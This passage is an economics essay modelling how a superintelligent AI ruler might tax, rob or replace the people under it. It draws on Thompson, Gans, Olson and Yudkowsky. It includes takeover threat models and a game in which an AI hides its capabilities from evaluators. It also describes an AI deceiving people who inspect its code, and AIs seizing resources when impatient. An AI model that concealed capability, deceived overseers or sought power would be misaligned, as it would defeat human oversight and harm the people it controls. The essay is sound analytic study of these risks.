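No human ruler has been impossible to remove, so economists have to use models to study such a ruler. The economist Henry Thompson does so in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. The AI in his model gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc, which people own, and it will get the zinc in whatever way takes the fewest resources. Thompson uses zinc as an example and thinks the same reasoning would apply to computer chips, labour or political power. He begins with an AI that people can control and then removes their protections one at a time.

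### When people can punish theft

At first the AI is only moderately powerful, and a government can punish it. The AI decides whether to buy zinc or steal it. If it steals, people decide whether to punish it, which would harm them too. The AI does best if it steals and people don't punish it, less well if it buys, and worst if it steals and people punish it.

Suppose people would lose 50 from an unpunished theft and 20 in total by punishing it. They would punish it, and the AI would foresee this and buy the zinc. If they would lose 80 by punishing it, they would let the theft pass, so the AI would steal. Thompson compares this to societies tolerating some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

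Thompson's argument applies to an AI with almost any goal, because it would have a reason to save resources. If people will punish theft, buying zinc uses fewer resources than stealing it.

But people can rely on this threat only while they know how strong the AI is. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) contains a game in which humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because too many such AIs would be misaligned. A capable AI gains V if humans let it continue. It can hide its ability at a cost ζ, and evaluators catch it with probability η. Hiding pays when

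(1 − η) · V > ζ.

If V is 100, hiding reduces the AI's payoff by 10, and evaluators catch half of all attempts, the AI can expect to gain 40 from hiding and nothing from honesty. An AI that cared about people would also gain by hiding. People might therefore still believe they could punish an AI after they had lost the power to do so.

People who expected the AI to start robbing them might act before it did. In Thompson's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), human authorities choose between trusting an advanced AI and striking first, while the AI chooses between cooperating and fighting. If the AI would gain more by fighting a trusting government than by cooperating with it, the only equilibrium is conflict. Thompson treats each level of AI power as a separate situation, so his model leaves out the period in which an AI outgrows human control,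 when a fight may be most likely.

### When people can leave

Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but that nearby AIs are just as strong. Each has a monopoly on theft in its own area. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival's area, and the local AI can respond by skimming, taking little enough that they keep their production where it is.

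The AI and the people now interact repeatedly, with no final period. If the local AI ever steals everything, people leave for good. An AI that cares enough about its later income therefore skims instead of stealing everything. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which AIs compete by taking less.

The threat to leave works only if some rival AI would take less than the local one. Thompson suggests that a rival might want less zinc or be more benevolent. People who left would also have to leave the ore behind, even if they could take their skills and some of their equipment. And an AI that can take whatever it likes could presumably stop them from leaving.

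Konrad and Skaperdas model competition between lords who stop their peasants from leaving. Each lord hires guards to protect his peasants from bandits. He also hires warriors to keep other lords out and his peasants in, and his share of the peasants depends on how many warriors he has compared with the other lords. He can't attract peasants by promising to take less, because they would believe the promise only if it matched the balance of force between him and them.

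The lords therefore compete by arming. When another lord enters, more people become warriors, fewer farm, and each lord earns less. New lords keep arriving until a lord earns hardly more than a peasant, and by then the fighting has used up almost all the gains from order.

In a simplified model, the waste grows with the number of rivals. Suppose rival AIs can extract 100 a year from a population between them, and each gets a share equal to its share of their total military spending. Two rivals would each spend 25 of the 50 they receive, wasting 50 in total. Ten rivals would each spend 9 of the 10 they receive, wasting 90. The people they rule would gain nothing from this rivalry, because no AI could increase its share by taxing them less.

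Thompson's model and this one give different results mainly because they rest on different assumptions about whether subjects can leave. Konrad and Skaperdas accept that many governments today compete for mobile people by offering lower taxes or other privileges. But they point out that rulers from ancient Mesopotamia to feudal Europe fought over people tied to the land. People living under AIs far stronger than themselves would probably be more like those tied to the land, unless the AIs had some reason to let them go. The AIs might agree not to fight each other, but then they could also agree not to compete for people.

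### When people are trapped

People may have nowhere to go because the AIs collude or because one is far stronger than the rest. This situation is the closest to life under a permanent AI ruler, and Thompson uses Olson's idea of an encompassing interest here. People make no decisions in this version of the game, and the AI chooses whether to buy their zinc, tax it or seize it all.

If the AI seizes everything, it gets S in the first year. People then have little reason to produce, so it gets only s in each later year. If it taxes them instead, it leaves them enough to make work worthwhile, so it gets T every year. Thompson assumes that S > T > s.

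The choice depends on the AI's discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the AI values a gain next year relative to the same gain now. If δ is 0.9, 100 units next year are worth 90 today, and 100 units the year after are worth 81.

Taxing for ever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Seizing everything is worth S now plus s in every later year, or S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore taxes when

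T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which rearranges to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

An AI that seizes everything gains S − T once and then loses T − s in every later year. An AI taxes instead if it cares enough about those losses.

Suppose S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5. The condition becomes 95δ ≥ 70, so δ must be at least about 0.74. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would value seizing at 105 and taxing at 60, so it would seize. At 0.9, seizing would be worth 145 and taxing 300.

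Thompson describes the conditions for restraint as surprisingly weak, and a threshold of 0.74 does not seem to require much patience. But the threshold depends on how much the AI can collect in tax and how far output falls after a seizure.

| First seizure (S) | Yearly tax (T) | Yearly take after a seizure (s) | Lowest δ at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 30 | 5 | 0.74 |
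| 100 | 10 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 30 | 25 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 30 | 30 | None |

In the last row, the AI gets as much each year from people it has robbed as from people it taxes, so no amount of patience would stop it from robbing them. People in the trapped case are safe from seizure only if it would make them produce much less afterwards. Thompson assumes that it would, because they would lose the incentive to work and perhaps some of the means.

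He expects a digital mind to be patient because it can last so long, and he warns that building AIs to care only about the near future might make powerful ones more dangerous. He also thinks an AI might commit to a fixed tax schedule to encourage people to produce more. All three suggestions depend on the AI gaining from a larger human output.

### When the AI has one chance to take

Thompson then drops the assumption that the AI has a lasting stake in human output. For example, many AIs might each have only a weak claim to the same people's zinc, so that each gets only one chance to take it. An AI in this position has no reason to leave anything for next year.

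People move first, producing either a lot of zinc or only enough for themselves. If they produce a lot, the AI takes it all, so they produce only what they need. The AI can then steal that small amount, ignore them, or pay them in advance to make more. It can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, which gives people something to bargain with even though they can't punish the AI.

Let E be what trade is worth to the AI, and I what it gets by ignoring people. Thompson assumes that E is larger than I, and that I is larger than what the AI would get by stealing people's few possessions, because theft would take energy and computing power that the AI could put to better use. An AI that pays in advance has to wait for its zinc, so trade is worth only βE to it, where β is its discount factor for that short wait. The AI pays if βE is at least I. With E at 10 and I at 4, it pays if β is at least 0.4.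 A less patient AI ignores people, and they live at subsistence.

This hopeful result depends on a ranking that Thompson reverses from one case to the next. For trapped people, he assumes that buying zinc is worth less to the AI than stealing what little they make after it has robbed them. That ranking makes no difference there, because an AI that can tax never buys. In the one-chance game, he assumes that trade is worth more to the AI than stealing from people who produce very little. If the earlier ranking still held, the AI would steal what little they produce instead of offering to trade. The two situations are similar enough that the change needs more justification than Thompson gives.

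The game also makes it too easy for people to keep their promise, because it leaves out the effort of mining zinc. People receive the same benefit from the advance payment whether or not they then do the work, and if they don't, the AI takes some of what they have, so keeping the promise is always better for them. If they would rather lose what the AI could take than do the work, they would keep the payment and not work, and an AI that foresaw this would not pay.

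Thompson's own payoffs don't quite support his claim that human welfare gets worse with each protection he removes. A patient AI that taxes trapped people leaves them with a loss, while one that pays in advance gives them the full gains from trade, the best result they can get in that game. On these numbers, people might prefer an AI with no lasting interest in them, provided they could make it pay before they produced anything.

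### Doing without people

Thompson concludes that people face unrestrained theft only if they cannot enforce rules against the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. The AI will not take everything if even one protection, whether enforcement, the ability to leave, or the AI's patience, is strong enough.

This conclusion holds for an AI that has to choose between buying, taxing and seizing. A real AI ruler might also remove people and use their land, energy and minerals itself. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that, for Europeans, the labour of Native Americans wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on.

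Patience protects people from seizure in this example, but once the AI has this option, enough patience leads it to replace them. Suppose that replacing people with machines would bring the AI a net loss of 200 in the first year and a gain of 40 in every later year, compared with 30 a year from taxing them. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would value replacement at 160 and taxation at 300, so it would keep taxing. At 0.99, replacement would be worth 3,760 and taxation 3,000, so it would replace them. The AI would switch at a discount factor of about 0.96.

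The figure of 40 is made up, and Thompson would probably dispute it. He assumes that people's output stays valuable because the AI has better uses for its computing power than making zinc. If he is right, the AI might never gain by replacing people. But then the safety of trapped people depends on that economic assumption at least as much as on the AI's patience.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal from them, but its activities might still harm them, as a factory's smoke harms its neighbours. Drawing on the economist Ronald Coase, he suggests that people might pay the AI to do less damage, and that they would try harder to reach a deal if the damage were greater. However, an AI that needs nothing from people has no obvious use for their payment.

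Few replies to Thompson seem to have been published. Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) reproduced his abstract and welcomed the paper, saying that the literature needed more formal models, but did not assess his argument.

### An AI that fears its own sub-agents

An older economic argument for restraint does not require the AI to value human output. It starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans asked whether such an AI would be willing to acquire the power it needed to do this.

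Gans models an economy without property rights, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. The AI starts with no power but can use resources to gain some. At first it has no one weaker to take from, so it must get its first resources some other way, perhaps by persuasion or trade. After that, it must use what it takes from weaker people to gain more power. If each increase in power lets it take more resources than the increase required, the AI eventually becomes stronger than every human and can take everything.

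Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals, and that to gain power it needs one that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip AI then has the same problem as the humans who built it. The specialist would be stronger than its maker and would take all the resources for its own purposes, so the paperclip AI would make no paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore does better if it never switches the specialist on.

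In Gans's model, an AI can safely create other AIs to do research, because they have no power to seize anything. Neither it nor the research AIs would create a power-seeking AI, since they would lose their resources to it. These AIs could get resources only through voluntary trade, so Gans concludes that they could not make people worse off. That would be much better for people than being taxed by Thompson's AI.

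Gans argues that even a specialist designed only to serve the paperclip AI would have to switch itself off once it had handed over enough power. But it would keep running as long as it saw some chance that its maker would need it again, and it might go on gathering power in case more was needed.

Gans leaves open a more serious objection, that an AI might be able to improve itself directly while keeping its original goals. It would then have no need for a dangerous specialist, and nothing in the model would stop it from taking everything. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, he also warns that a human could build an AI whose goal was power, and he considers this the greater risk.

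Exact copies of the ruler might also avoid the problem. MacAskill's imagined regime fills its posts with such copies, and if they all wanted more paperclips, they would have nothing to fight over. Copies of a dictator might be less reliable if each wanted to rule in person.

An AI ruler's fear of its own sub-agents could make things worse for people already living under it. If the AI has a discount factor of 0.9 and a 20 percent chance each year of losing power to a sub-agent, next year's revenue is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 times as much to it as this year's. That is below the threshold of 0.74 in the earlier example, so the AI would do better to seize everything now.

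## Whether a permanent ruler would be patient and keep its promises

The 0.72 in that last example combines how much the AI cares about next year's revenue with how likely it is to be in power to collect it. An immortal ruler may have a weak hold on power, or may be secure but care little about the future. Even a secure and patient ruler may fail to convince anyone that it will keep its word. Olson's argument works best for a ruler that expects to stay in power, cares about what happens later and can convince its subjects that it won't rob them, and a long life guarantees none of these.

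### Why subjects wish the king a long life

Much of the return on an investment arrives years later. Olson argues that a ruler who expects to be gone by then gains by seizing any asset worth more today than the tax it would bring in during his reign. He also gains by defaulting on his debts, neglecting to enforce long-term contracts and printing money to spend, even though inflation follows.

Suppose a king can seize a mill and sell it for 100, or leave it with its owner and collect 10 a year in tax. If he expects to rule for five years, he will collect only 50 in tax, so he seizes the mill. If he expects to rule for 20, he will collect 200, so he taxes it instead.

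Olson thinks dynasties lengthen a king's horizon and also solve a problem that absolute power creates. An absolute ruler can't allow any institution strong enough to install his successor, because it would also be strong enough to remove him. So when he dies, nobody has the authority to decide who follows him. If everyone expects the king's son to inherit, a fight over the succession is less likely, even though the son is almost never the most talented person for the job.

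An AI ruler that never handed over power would avoid this problem. But it might want to upgrade itself, and the new version could have different goals. An AI that wants more zinc in the world has a stake in what happens after the upgrade if its successor will also want zinc, just as a ruler with an heir has a stake in what happens after his death. It may have no such stake if the successor might want something else.

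An AI that expects humans to retrain it, or a rival to overthrow it, also has a short horizon, even if it has many backups. It might be most dangerous early on, while someone could still remove it, much as armed groups in Congo plundered villages they could no longer tax.

### A long life does not make an agent patient

Thompson expects a digital mind to be patient because most of its existence lies in the future. But an agent with many years ahead of it may still give little weight to the later ones.

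If an AI lives forever, has a discount factor of 0.5 and receives the same income every year, it values all its income after this year at 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which adds up to 1, the same as this year's income. If it expected to last only ten more years, it would value the income from those years at 0.999 of this year's, so living forever adds only about a thousandth of a year's income.

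With a discount factor of 0.99, an income of 1 a year is worth about 9.5 over the next ten years and 99 over an endless future. A long life makes a great difference to an agent that is already patient and hardly any to one that isn't. An immortal ruler with a discount factor of 0.8 would value the taxes from the mill at 10/(1 − 0.8), or 50, so it would seize the mill, just like the king who expected to rule for five years.

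A better argument for patience starts from an AI's goals. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, no matter when, has no reason to prefer a paperclip made this year to one made in a thousand years. But even an AI that could run forever has a reason to prefer the present if it wants to finish a task by Friday.

Patience also has a drawback if the ruler has rivals. Skaperdas points out that when the winner of a war gains a lasting advantage, rulers who care more about the future fight harder. Suppose two equally strong AIs could share a territory that yields 100 a year. Each would get 50 and spend 20 on arms to keep the other out, leaving 30. If they fought, neither would earn anything this year, but the winner would have all 100 every year after that. With an even chance of winning, war is worth 50δ/(1 − δ) to each, and peace is worth 30/(1 − δ), so they fight if the discount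 factor δ is above 0.6. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would tax people instead of seizing everything in Thompson's example, but it would also start this war.

### How patient language models are

Researchers have begun to measure how much existing AI systems discount future rewards. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. The models' discount rates were between a third and an eighth of the human rate. A payment of $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 today at the human rate and roughly $70 to $86 at the models' rates.

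This patience was not stable. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, a small one became less patient and one twice its size became more patient. In another test, the small model was given a deadline of one to five years and chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Leading models, including GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, got at least 95 percent of these choices right, so the small model's failure may not be good evidence about more capable systems. Even so, the smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule that failed over longer periods.

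*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found inconsistent choices. Most of the models tested, including several that reason before they answer, did not reliably become more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rose.

It isn't clear whose patience these tests measure. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model said that it had no use for money and had estimated how impatient a typical person would be. Models don't always explain their behaviour accurately, but this explanation is plausible. In *EconEvals* (2025), models choose between $100 now and another sum later on behalf of a user, so their choices may reveal more about the advice they give than about their own preferences. An AI might treat resources that served its own goals quite differently.

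The results weaken Thompson's inference from lifespan. People can copy and back up all these models, yet patience varies from model to model and from question to question. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the small model's patience directly by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity. This multiplied its odds of preferring a long-term answer to a short-term one by about 3.4.

### Short-sighted AI, before and after it has power

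If developers can adjust an AI's patience, they could make it short-sighted. Thompson cites the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and Elliott Thornley, who suggest that such an AI would be less likely to seek power or resist being shut down. He warns that the plan could backfire, because a powerful AI that cared only about the near future would take everything immediately.

The two sides consider different stages. Carlsmith and Thornley are concerned with an AI that people can still shut down. Gaining power usually takes effort now and pays off later, so an AI that cares little about the future has less reason to try. Thompson starts from an AI that is already too strong to punish.

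His earlier example can cover both stages. Suppose an AI must first spend 40 to gain power. Once in power, it can either seize 100 at once and 5 in each later year, or tax people and get 30 every year.

| Discount factor | Value of power once it has it | Value today if takeover takes 5 years | Value today if takeover takes 1 year | What it does in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 3 | 52 | Seizes everything |
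| 0.9 | 300 | 177 | 270 | Taxes |

The short-sighted AI does not try to take over if doing so would take five years, because power is worth only 3 to it today. If it could take over in one year, it would do so and then seize everything. The patient AI takes over in both cases and then taxes people.

Short-sightedness therefore protects people only while a takeover would require a lot of time or resources. If people handed power to the AI themselves, the AI would not have to wait, and Thompson's warning would apply in full. A developer has reason to prefer a short-sighted system if they expect to stay in control and a patient one if they expect to lose control, but they have to choose before knowing which will happen.

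### A ruler with no revolt to fear

Even if a permanent ruler were patient, it would have one less reason for restraint, because it would not fear losing power. Grossman and Noh's *A Theory of Kleptocracy with Probabilistic Survival and Reputation* (1990) models a ruler who wants only revenue but whose chance of survival depends on his policies. Their *Proprietary Public-Finance and Economic Welfare* (1994) adds productive public services. In both models, fear of losing power can make the ruler tax less, and in the second it can also make him spend more on his subjects.

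Suppose people would produce 100 a year without taxes, and each percentage point of tax reduces output by 1. A 25 percent tax then raises 18.75 a year, and a 50 percent tax raises 25, the maximum. Each ruler below is certain to collect this year's tax and discounts future tax only for the risk of losing power.

| Ruler | Yearly chance of survival at 25% tax | Yearly chance of survival at 50% tax | Expected total revenue at 25% | Expected total revenue at 50% |
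|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure whatever he does | 95% | 95% | 375 | 500 |
| Secure only if he taxes lightly | 95% | 90% | 375 | 250 |
| Insecure whatever he does | 60% | 55% | 47 | 56 |

Only the ruler in the middle row chooses the lower rate. The insecure ruler has little future to protect, and the secure one can't lose his future by taxing heavily.

The insecure ruler also has trouble making people believe him. After the harvest, any ruler could break his promise and take the whole of national income, Y. Let w be the weight he gives to next year's revenue, after allowing for both impatience and the risk of losing power. If he keeps to a tax rate of t, he gets tY every year, which is worth tY/(1 − w). If he takes everything and nobody ever plants again, he gets Y once. He keeps his promise if tY/(1 − w) is at least Y, or

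t ≥ 1 − w.

People will not believe a promise to keep the tax rate below 1 − w. The lowest rate they will believe is 5 percent if w is 0.95 and 40 percent if w is 0.6. If w is 0.3, the lowest is 70 percent, which raises only 21 because it discourages so much work. A rate of 50 percent would raise more, but people would not trust the ruler to keep to it.

Grossman (2000), in *The state*, calls the possibility of revolt "a two-edged sword". It gives a ruler a motive to tax lightly, but if it makes his future too uncertain, nobody believes he will keep taxes low.

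A patient AI that no one could remove would have a w close to 1. Its subjects could believe a promise of very low taxes, but the AI would have no reason to make one, because it would do best to charge 50 percent. Grossman expects the same of rulers who survive whatever they do, and his examples are the great empires and dynasties that suppressed every challenger for generations. He adds that such a state may neglect public goods. In Acemoglu's model in *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States* (2005), the ruler of an excessively strong state taxes so heavily that he stifles economic activity.

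Competition among copies of the AI would not restore the missing threat. Grossman argues that only an outsider can discipline a ruling group, because insiders who take turns in office still share the proceeds. He compares the outsider to a new firm whose possible arrival keeps a monopolist's prices down.

### Promises that no court can enforce

An autocrat has good reason to promise never to confiscate property, since people invest more if they believe him. But Olson points out that no court can enforce the promise, because a ruler whom a court could overrule would not be an autocrat. Olson knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had consistently respected their subjects' property and contracts.

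People in secure democracies set up trusts for their great-grandchildren, even though their leaders often have shorter terms than autocrats. These people rely on courts and laws that outlast any particular leader. Even if an AI ruler planned a thousand years ahead, its subjects would lack this protection, which makes people confident enough to invest for the long term.

A ruler's interest in future revenue can partly replace a court, as the condition on w shows. But that calculation assumed that people would never plant again after a betrayal. Skaperdas doubts such threats, because a ruler who has cheated can apologise and ask everyone to return to the old arrangement, and they would gain by agreeing. The threat is also hard to carry out because people need to plant in order to eat.

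Suppose the tax rate is 50 percent, national income is 50, and people stop work for only one year after a seizure. A ruler who keeps his promise gets 25 this year and 25 next year. If he breaks it, he gets 50 this year and nothing next year, and then everything returns to normal. A ruler with even a slight preference for earlier income would therefore seize every second harvest. If people stopped work for two years, they would deter a ruler whose w was above about 0.62, but they would have to go without two harvests.

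Weapons give subjects another way to punish a ruler. In *Organizing Violence*, Bates, Greif and Singh (2002) ask when a specialist in violence will protect people instead of preying on them. In their model, two groups divide their time between work, combat training and leisure, and pay the specialist a share of their income. If he robs either group, people stop paying, arm themselves and work less, and he has to live by plunder.

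Say each group produces 100 and pays 20, so that he collects 40 a year. He could also attack one group to take its remaining 80. If he has an even chance of success and the attack costs him 10, he can expect to gain 30. From then on, plunder brings in only 20 a year instead of 40. He refrains from attacking if

20δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 30,

which means that δ must be at least 0.6. If his attack were certain to succeed, he would gain 70, and δ would have to be at least 0.78. If people's weapons were so useless that he could plunder 35 a year afterwards, it would have to be at least 0.93. As in Thompson's model, patience would not restrain him at all if plunder paid as well as taxes. An AI far stronger than its subjects would be close to this case, unless they produced much less.

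Bates and colleagues also find that the tax must fall within a narrow range. If it is too low, the specialist does better by plundering. Their example is Liberia in the 1980s, where government revenue collapsed, soldiers began to harass citizens and officers extracted bribes from foreign firms. If the tax is too high, the specialist has so much to lose that he no longer has reason to punish a group that attacks its neighbour or refuses to pay, because that would end the arrangement.

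### Rulers who gain from being checked

An autocrat may do better if he gives other people the power to remove him. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models leaders who fight for control of an island and its revenue. A leader needs captains to fight for him, so he promises to pay them if he wins, but once he has won, he is tempted to cheat them. If each captain deals with him alone, none can tell whether he has cheated the others, and few will trust him.

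The leader can solve this problem by gathering his captains in a court, where they will hear about it if he cheats any of them. In Myerson's numerical example, a new challenger arrives every five years on average. A leader without a court can't recruit anyone if his rivals have more than about 12 captains each. If the captains can agree to abandon him at the next battle, but can't depose him themselves, the limit is about 16. If they can depose him at once, it rises to 38. Rivals who all have such strong courts end up with 30 captains each, so a leader without one can't recruit anyone to fight them.

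England may have gained from similar limits after the Glorious Revolution, when it became able to borrow large sums cheaply. According to Grossman, the economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that lenders felt safe because a stronger Parliament checked the king, while the king still checked Parliament.

Myerson's leader accepts a court because he needs supporters against the next challenger. If challengers came every 500 years instead of every five, Myerson's formula would lower the limit of 16 to fewer than four. The leader would then have little to fear from losing his captains and little reason to pay them, so his promises would be worth less. A permanent AI ruler would have no challengers, and if it filled its army and offices with copies of itself, it would need no human captains either.

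An AI that was still trying to gain power might need human allies, and so might have a reason to accept a court. But the allies would be safe only if they could still depose it after it had won, in which case it would not be a permanent ruler.

### Could an AI bind itself?

Thompson suggests that, besides a fixed tax schedule, an AI could promise a hard cap on its share or a legal process before it took anything. He notes that human rulers have sometimes limited their own powers so that their subjects would invest. However, he doesn't explain what would stop the AI from abandoning its limits once people had invested.

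Written rules alone would not be enough to bind a permanent ruler. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions bind a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens people who could challenge him. By this argument, a constitution that left every important post to copies of the AI would not bind it.

A machine has one possible advantage over a king, because people can, in principle, examine the program that makes its decisions. An AI could write a tax cap into its own code and publish the code. But to trust the cap, its subjects would have to know that the published program was the one in power, that no other copy was acting outside its limits, and that the AI could not change it later. They would also have to understand the program well enough to find any hidden exceptions. If the AI controlled the computers and was much more capable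 than the inspectors, it could probably deceive them on all these points. Even if they confirmed that it was patient, someone might later alter its patience, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues did with a much simpler system.

Outside enforcement is more reliable, but it needs someone strong enough to provide it. Skaperdas describes how the warring clans of medieval Genoa hired an outsider, called a podesta, each year to keep the peace. They limited his power so that he could not help one clan defeat the others, and the arrangement seems to have worked for decades. Several AIs of similar strength might create a common enforcer in the same way, but they could use it to stop fighting each other without protecting the people they ruled. A single dominant AI would have no equals to set one up with.

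The AI could also hand over something valuable as a pledge. When King John of England made peace with his barons in Magna Carta, he granted them four strategic castles as security. An AI ruler might similarly let people control the power stations that supplied its computers. The pledge would be worth little if the AI could easily take the stations back. If it couldn't, people could switch it off, so it would no longer be a permanent ruler, although it might collect more tax because people trusted it.

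## Whether an AI ruler would need what people produce

A ruler's patience and credible promises protect people only if those people produce something the ruler wants. An AI ruler might own machines that could farm, mine, build and fight. If it could do without people's output, its encompassing interest in that output would do little to protect them.

Great wealth would not by itself end an AI's interest in its subjects. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and the AI takes half, while its machines produce another 9,950. Taxes then supply half a percent of its income. It would still gain by spending 10 on a road that raised people's output by 30, because it would collect 15 more in taxes.

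But it would have no reason to build the road if it could spend the same 10 on machines that returned 20. If a unit spent on machines returns R, the reciprocal rule changes, and a ruler with share s funds public goods only until the last unit raises people's income by R/s instead of 1/s. With a share of one half and an R of 2, that threshold rises from 2 to 4. The better the ruler's other investments are, the less it spends on people, even if they are as productive as before.

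### Better at everything, and still short of time

Thompson argues that an AI could be better than people at every task and still want their work. His argument rests on comparative advantage, a principle usually credited to the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other things to make that good than anyone else would. Thompson supposes that an AI could make zinc more efficiently than people can, but could also use its computing power to design nanomachines or solve problems in interstellar engineering. To make zinc, the AI would have to give up a lot of this valuable design work. People would give up much less, so the AI would let them make the zinc and tax what they produced.

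Suppose that in one day an AI ruler's machine can make 10 kilograms of zinc or solve 10 design problems, while a person can make 2 kilograms of zinc or solve a tenth of a problem. In the time it takes each of them to make a kilogram of zinc, the machine could solve one design problem and the person only a twentieth of one. If ten people make 20 kilograms a day and the AI takes half, it gets as much zinc as the machine could make in a day, so the machine can solve ten design problems instead. The AI gains from the tax even though its machine is five times as good as a person at making zinc.

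The gain is this large only if the AI is short of machines. If it can build and run another machine by giving up the equivalent of two design problems a day, 10 kilograms of zinc are worth two problems to it, because it could get the zinc from that machine instead of from people. Human work is therefore worth less to the AI when machines are easier to copy, even if people do the work as well as before.

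A model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) shows a similar effect on wages. When firms can copy AI workers, the price of output falls to the cost of running an AI worker. Human specialists' wages drop from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, though all fourteen people in the model keep their jobs. They can stay employed alongside better AI as long as a wage low enough to compete is at least as much as they could get by leaving.

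### When trade pays but upkeep does not

Yudkowsky accepts the law of comparative advantage. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he imagines two countries that make hot dogs and buns, one of them faster at both. By trading, they cut the total time they need to make 60 of each from 76 hours to 70. But the calculation assumes that the workers exist, and it leaves out what they eat and what someone else could do with their land.

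Horses are the usual example of what can happen when someone has to pay for workers' upkeep. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes a tractor that can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles of freight in a day, and a horse that can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles in the same time. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, and if it ploughs one acre, the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles.

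If a horse's hauling earns a farmer a dollar a day and keeping the horse costs $1.50 a day, he would use it as long as he had it, but he would do better to get rid of it.

American farmers and hauliers did roughly this with their horses. The number of horses in the United States had fallen 70 percent from its peak by 1950 and 85 percent by 1960. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to keep and slowed their decline but did not stop it. *Machines Replacing Humans* (2012) quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark as saying that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed". Alfred Marshall applied the same test to people more than a century ago in *Principles of Economics*, where he wrote that slaves who would not work without expensive comforts would either get those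 comforts or disappear, like horses "that did not earn their keep".

An AI ruler would have to count the land, energy and materials that people take up, as well as their food, because those resources could support machines instead. People are worth keeping for their output only if they pass the upkeep test, meaning that the ruler gets more from them than it could get from the same resources without them.

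In the zinc example, the AI collects 10 kilograms a day from ten people. Suppose they use enough land and energy to run half a machine, which would make 5 kilograms. The AI does better to keep them. If machines later need only a quarter as much land and energy, the same resources could run two machines and make 20 kilograms. The ten people still make as much zinc as before, and taxing them still pays better than leaving them alone, but now they fail the test. (The example leaves out the cost of building the machines and removing the people, which would delay the change.)

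The land people live on might not be valuable to an AI ruler at first. A ruler with few machines could put them in deserts, and people elsewhere would occupy almost nothing it wanted. It would want their land once it had used up the better sites, so people living near good ore or cheap power would probably fail the test first.

Yudkowsky has a much later stage in mind, when a superintelligence could surround the Sun with solar collectors. He disputes the argument that it would leave Earth alone because Earth intercepts only about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's light. He compares this to expecting Bernard Arnault to give a stranger $77, the same share of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault might pay $77 for a cookie, but only if he wanted it that much and could not get one more cheaply elsewhere. For the AI to leave people Earth's sunlight, they would have to use it to make something the AI valued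 more than whatever it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

He also calculates that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone alive, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food takes much more energy than that, but a ruler that valued people for their own sake could easily supply it. A ruler that wanted only their output would still compare even this small use of energy with what it got in return.

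Yudkowsky's argument depends on an AI that keeps finding uses for more energy. A ruler that needed only a few power stations to meet its goals would have no use for everyone's land, but it would not need their taxes either. He expects developers to keep building systems that pursue their goals more forcefully, because these solve harder problems and earn more money.

### How people differ from horses

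*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that AI threatens human workers less than engines threatened horses. It gives three reasons: people can learn to use new technology, while horses could not learn to drive tractors; AI is a less perfect substitute for people than engines were for horses; and people own the AI systems and will spend part of the profits on things other people make. The last reason does not apply under an AI ruler, since the profits would go to the AI.

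The first reason depends on how fast different kinds of technology improve. In the discussion below the essay on horses, its author sketches a model in which each machine can either work alone or help a worker. As independent machines get better, owners give fewer machines to workers, who then produce less. With the usual assumption that labour counts for two thirds and machines for one third when they work together, wages grow at a yearly rate of

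(3h − m)/2,

where h is the growth rate of the technology that helps workers and m is that of machines working alone. If h is 2 percent, wages hold steady when m is 6 percent. At an m of 10 percent, they fall by 2 percent a year and halve in about 35 years.

Wages in this model equal what an extra worker adds to output. Under an AI ruler, wages would have to cover both the worker's living costs and the tax, so the ruler could collect nothing once wages fell to subsistence. The model shows that better tools for workers are not enough to prevent this if independent machines improve more than three times as fast as those tools, but it does not predict that wages will fall that far.

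### The intelligence curse

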